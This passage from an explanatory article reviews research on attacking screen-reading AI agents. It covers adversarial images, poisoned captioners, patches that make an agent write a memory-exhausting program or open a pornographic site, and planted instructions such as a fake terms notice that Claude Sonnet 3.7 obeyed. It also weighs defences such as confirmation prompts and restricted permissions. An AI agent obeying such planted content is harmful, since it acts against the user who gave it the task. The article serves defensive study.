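| GPT-4V with a separate captioner | 67% |
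| GPT-4o with a separate captioner | 31% |
| GPT-4o writing its own captions | 19% |
| GPT-4o without captions | 10% |
| GPT-4o with captioner and reflection, evaluator not attacked | 25% |
| GPT-4o with captioner and reflection, evaluator attacked | 36% |
| GPT-4o with captioner and search, scorer not attacked | 26% |
| GPT-4o with captioner and search, scorer attacked | 38% |

The captioner is a small network that describes each picture in words for the main model. Developers add it because it helps agents complete ordinary tasks, but its weights were public, so the attacker had access to them. Under attack, 92% of its captions contained the attacker's text. GPT-4o also received the screenshot, which could have exposed the false caption, but it still did what the attacker wanted in about a third of those cases.

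The captioner misreads the picture, but GPT-4o receives a readable sentence that it could reject. The attack's success therefore depends partly on how much GPT-4o relies on the caption. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

Reflection and search both use extra inference-time compute. With reflection, an evaluator reviews what the agent did, and if it rejects the attempt, it writes a critique and the agent tries once more. With search, the agent proposes several actions and a scoring model picks one. Both methods lowered the attack success rate when the evaluator or scoring model received a true caption, and raised it when that model received an altered one.

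With 200 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between two of these rates is about nine points, so the rise from 31% with no evaluator to 36% with an attacked one could be chance. The effect of letting the attacker reach the checking model is clearer, at 11 points for reflection and 12 for search. Extra computation helped most when the checking model had information that the attacker hadn't changed.

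### Patches that take over the output

Some altered pictures make an agent write a particular piece of code rather than misidentify something. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested pictures that covered about a seventh of the screen, as part of the desktop wallpaper or in a social media post. The agent, built on the open model Llama 3.2 Vision, then wrote a program that either used up the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website.

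The patches worked every time on new requests and new screens when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose more randomly. Patches that the agent came across partway through a task worked only 38% to 67% of the time on new screens.

A patch designed for three versions of Llama 3.2 worked at least nine times in ten on each, but failed on a fourth version it wasn't designed for. Aichberger and colleagues argue that attacks that rarely succeed could still do a lot of damage if hundreds of millions of people used agents that read screens.

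The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the harmful program exactly, so in every successful case the model had skipped the reasoning that these agents normally write first. More inference-time compute doesn't help if the attack prevents the model from using it. However, they didn't test a model trained to reason at length, which might be harder to divert this way.

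### Misreading a picture and trusting a stranger

Many attacks on agents use ordinary readable text, such as an instruction in a product review or a pop-up with a fake button. The agent reads the text correctly and wrongly trusts it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes an early screen-operating agent, lists "model mistakes" and "prompt injections" as separate risks. An adversarial image doesn't fit neatly under either, because someone else causes the model's mistake.

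A model has more information to reason from when the planted instruction is readable, because the user's real request is still intact. The request was also intact when longer reasoning helped OpenAI's o1 models resist instructions planted in web pages. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measures how far an agent's state when it reads a planted instruction already determines whether it will obey. Turning on thinking in the open model Qwen3-8B lowered this measure by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the decision moved into the reasoning.

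That decision can still go wrong. In most of the runs where agents obeyed the planted instruction, they had discussed it early in their reasoning. In an example from *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting negative reviews when it found a fake terms-and-conditions notice. It reasoned that it had to accept the terms to see the reviews, and clicked the attacker's button. It resisted a differently worded attack on a related task.

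Even harmless text can mislead reasoning models. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant hints or unrelated pictures to science questions. The hints lowered accuracy by about six points in each of two open reasoning models, while adding a picture to a text-only question changed it by about one point or less.

Current agents can detect a hidden instruction without following it. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tested web agents on images containing such instructions. An agent using Gemini 3 Flash detected the instructions in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for the baseline images, but took a harmful action in only 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for the baseline images.

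An altered product photo can influence an agent's choice without containing any instruction for the agent to reject. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, changed one photo by up to 8/255 on a shopping page with five similar products. Their attack draws the model's internal attention to that photo, so it changes which product the agent prefers, but not necessarily what the agent thinks the product is. With full access to the models, they got agents to choose the product 83.7% of the time, up from 20.7% with the unaltered photo.

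Two of the four models tested, GLM-4.6V and EvoCUA, were trained to reason explicitly. They chose the altered product about 79% and 69% of the time, while Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL chose it 89% and 98% of the time. The reasoning models did somewhat better, but the models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap. All four chose the altered product far more often than chance.

Comparing prompts within one model gives no evidence that writing a thought first helps. Qwen3-VL chose the altered product 93% to 94% of the time when it wrote a thought before acting and 81% of the time when it didn't. However, this comparison is biased against prompts that ask for a thought, because Seip and Hein had computed the attack on one of them. They also asked each model to reflect on its choice, which lowered the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL but only from 82.5% to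 82.3% on GLM-4.6V.

### Figures for agents in 2026

AI companies now publish test results for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads. The table combines some of these results with results for altered images. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and The Decoder for Opus 5. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores, for which higher is better, come from OpenAI, as reported in Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*.

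| Agent | Kind of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen with extended thinking | Planted instructions | 17.8% success after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| The same, with extra safeguards | Planted instructions | 57.1% success after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Planted instructions | 0% success in 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | Planted instructions | 2.0% success after 15 attempts |
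| GPT-5.6 Sol, connected apps | Planted instructions | Score of 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, search and function calls | Planted instructions | Score of 0.910 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web agent | Instructions hidden in an altered image | 4.0% success |
| GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, shopping | Altered photo, computed on open models | Within a few points of the unaltered photo |

Resistance to planted instructions seems to have improved quickly, although the tests for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 differ too much for a direct comparison. The Opus 4.6 results also show why a single attempt is a weak test: attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt, but 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed. The lower actual figure suggests that some scenarios were very hard to break, while others could be broken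 with repeated attempts.

None of the system-card figures in the table measures misperception. Claude Opus 5 resisted every planted instruction in the browser test, but when Jia and colleagues asked it to describe altered photographs, their attack succeeded 75.6% of the time. Those photographs filled the whole image, whereas a product photo is a small part of a screenshot. In a side test by Wu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 29% of the time with a small altered picture in a large screenshot, and 55% with a larger picture in a smaller screenshot.

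Seip and Hein's attack had a low success rate on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is mildly reassuring. But both models are small, and the attack was designed for models whose internals the attacker can inspect.

### Limiting the harm from a misread screen

Filtering the pictures doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Han and colleagues' attack from 91.9% to 75.2%. Strong random noise lowered it to 45.7%, but also cut the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 58.5%. Diffusion purifiers worked better on the shopping pages that Lin and colleagues tested, but Seip and Hein argue that running one at every step would make an agent too slow. Developers therefore also need ways to limit the harm an agent can do when it misreads a screen.

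An altered photo can't affect an agent that reads the text and labels in a page's code instead of looking at a screenshot. The agent loses this protection if it also gets a screenshot. In Han and colleagues' test shop, agents given both chose the attacker's item 96.2% of the time, because the model still relied on the screenshot to tell similar items apart.

Without screenshots, an agent can't do any task that requires looking at a picture, including all 200 of Wu and colleagues' tasks. Sellers can also still attack it through the text they write. When the team planted instructions in an item's text, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 40% of the time, four times as often as altering a photo did when the agent had no captions.

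An agent can ask the user to confirm before it spends money. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's confirmation score was 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 in general. Confirmation is a good defence against adversarial images in particular, because they still look normal to a person. If the agent picks a green mug for a user who wanted a blue one, the user will see that it is green, provided that the confirmation shows the seller's photo and not just the agent's description.

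Confirming each purchase takes the user time and attention. Suppose attackers have altered a photo on one shopping page in 100, and the attack works 84% of the time. A user then has to check about 120 purchases to catch one mistake, and may well stop looking carefully. Confirmation is also less useful when the attacker's product is a reasonable match, as in Seip and Hein's test, because the user may see nothing wrong with it.

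Asking the user only about actions that look risky would reduce interruptions, but it can miss this kind of attack. Han and colleagues tried WebGuard, which rates the risk of each action before the agent carries it out, and the attack succeeded exactly as often as before. The user had asked the agent to buy a product, so the purchase itself looked safe.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm an attack can do, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. The agent that Aichberger and colleagues attacked could run any Python program it wrote. If it could only click and type in a browser, it could not have run the program that used up the computer's memory. But a restricted agent can do less, and a user who wants it to manage files or run programs has to grant those permissions again. A spending limit would cap the loss from a wrong purchase, but the agent could still buy the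 wrong item.

An agent could check the photo against the listing's title, which might include the green mug's colour and so reveal the conflict. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that such text helps. In a side test, adding text that described the original picture lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 23 points, depending on the size of the picture and the screenshot. But the seller can also change the title. A price or product code from the shop's own records is better evidence, because the seller's photo can't change it. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish (2026)* describes an altered photo that steers an agent told to buy the cheapest item towards a more expensive one. Checking the recorded prices would be enough to catch this.

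A second source is less dependable when it is the same kind of model. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o caption every picture separately and replace any caption that didn't match. This lowered the success rate of the attack on the captioner to nearly zero, but it required many more calls to the model, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. An attacker could also target GPT-4o's captions, 38% of which had followed the attacker's text in the earlier test. Han and colleagues' attack doesn't depend on captions, and a similar check lowered its success rate only from 91.9% to 90.5%.

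In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) separately check the part of the screen an agent is about to click and the agent's written reasoning, and block the action if either looks dangerous. The two checks together worked better than either alone, but someone has to write and maintain descriptions of what is dangerous in each setting. The checks could stop an agent from clicking "delete" when it misreads the button as "save". They are less likely to stop it from buying a green mug, since neither the button nor the stated reason would look dangerous.
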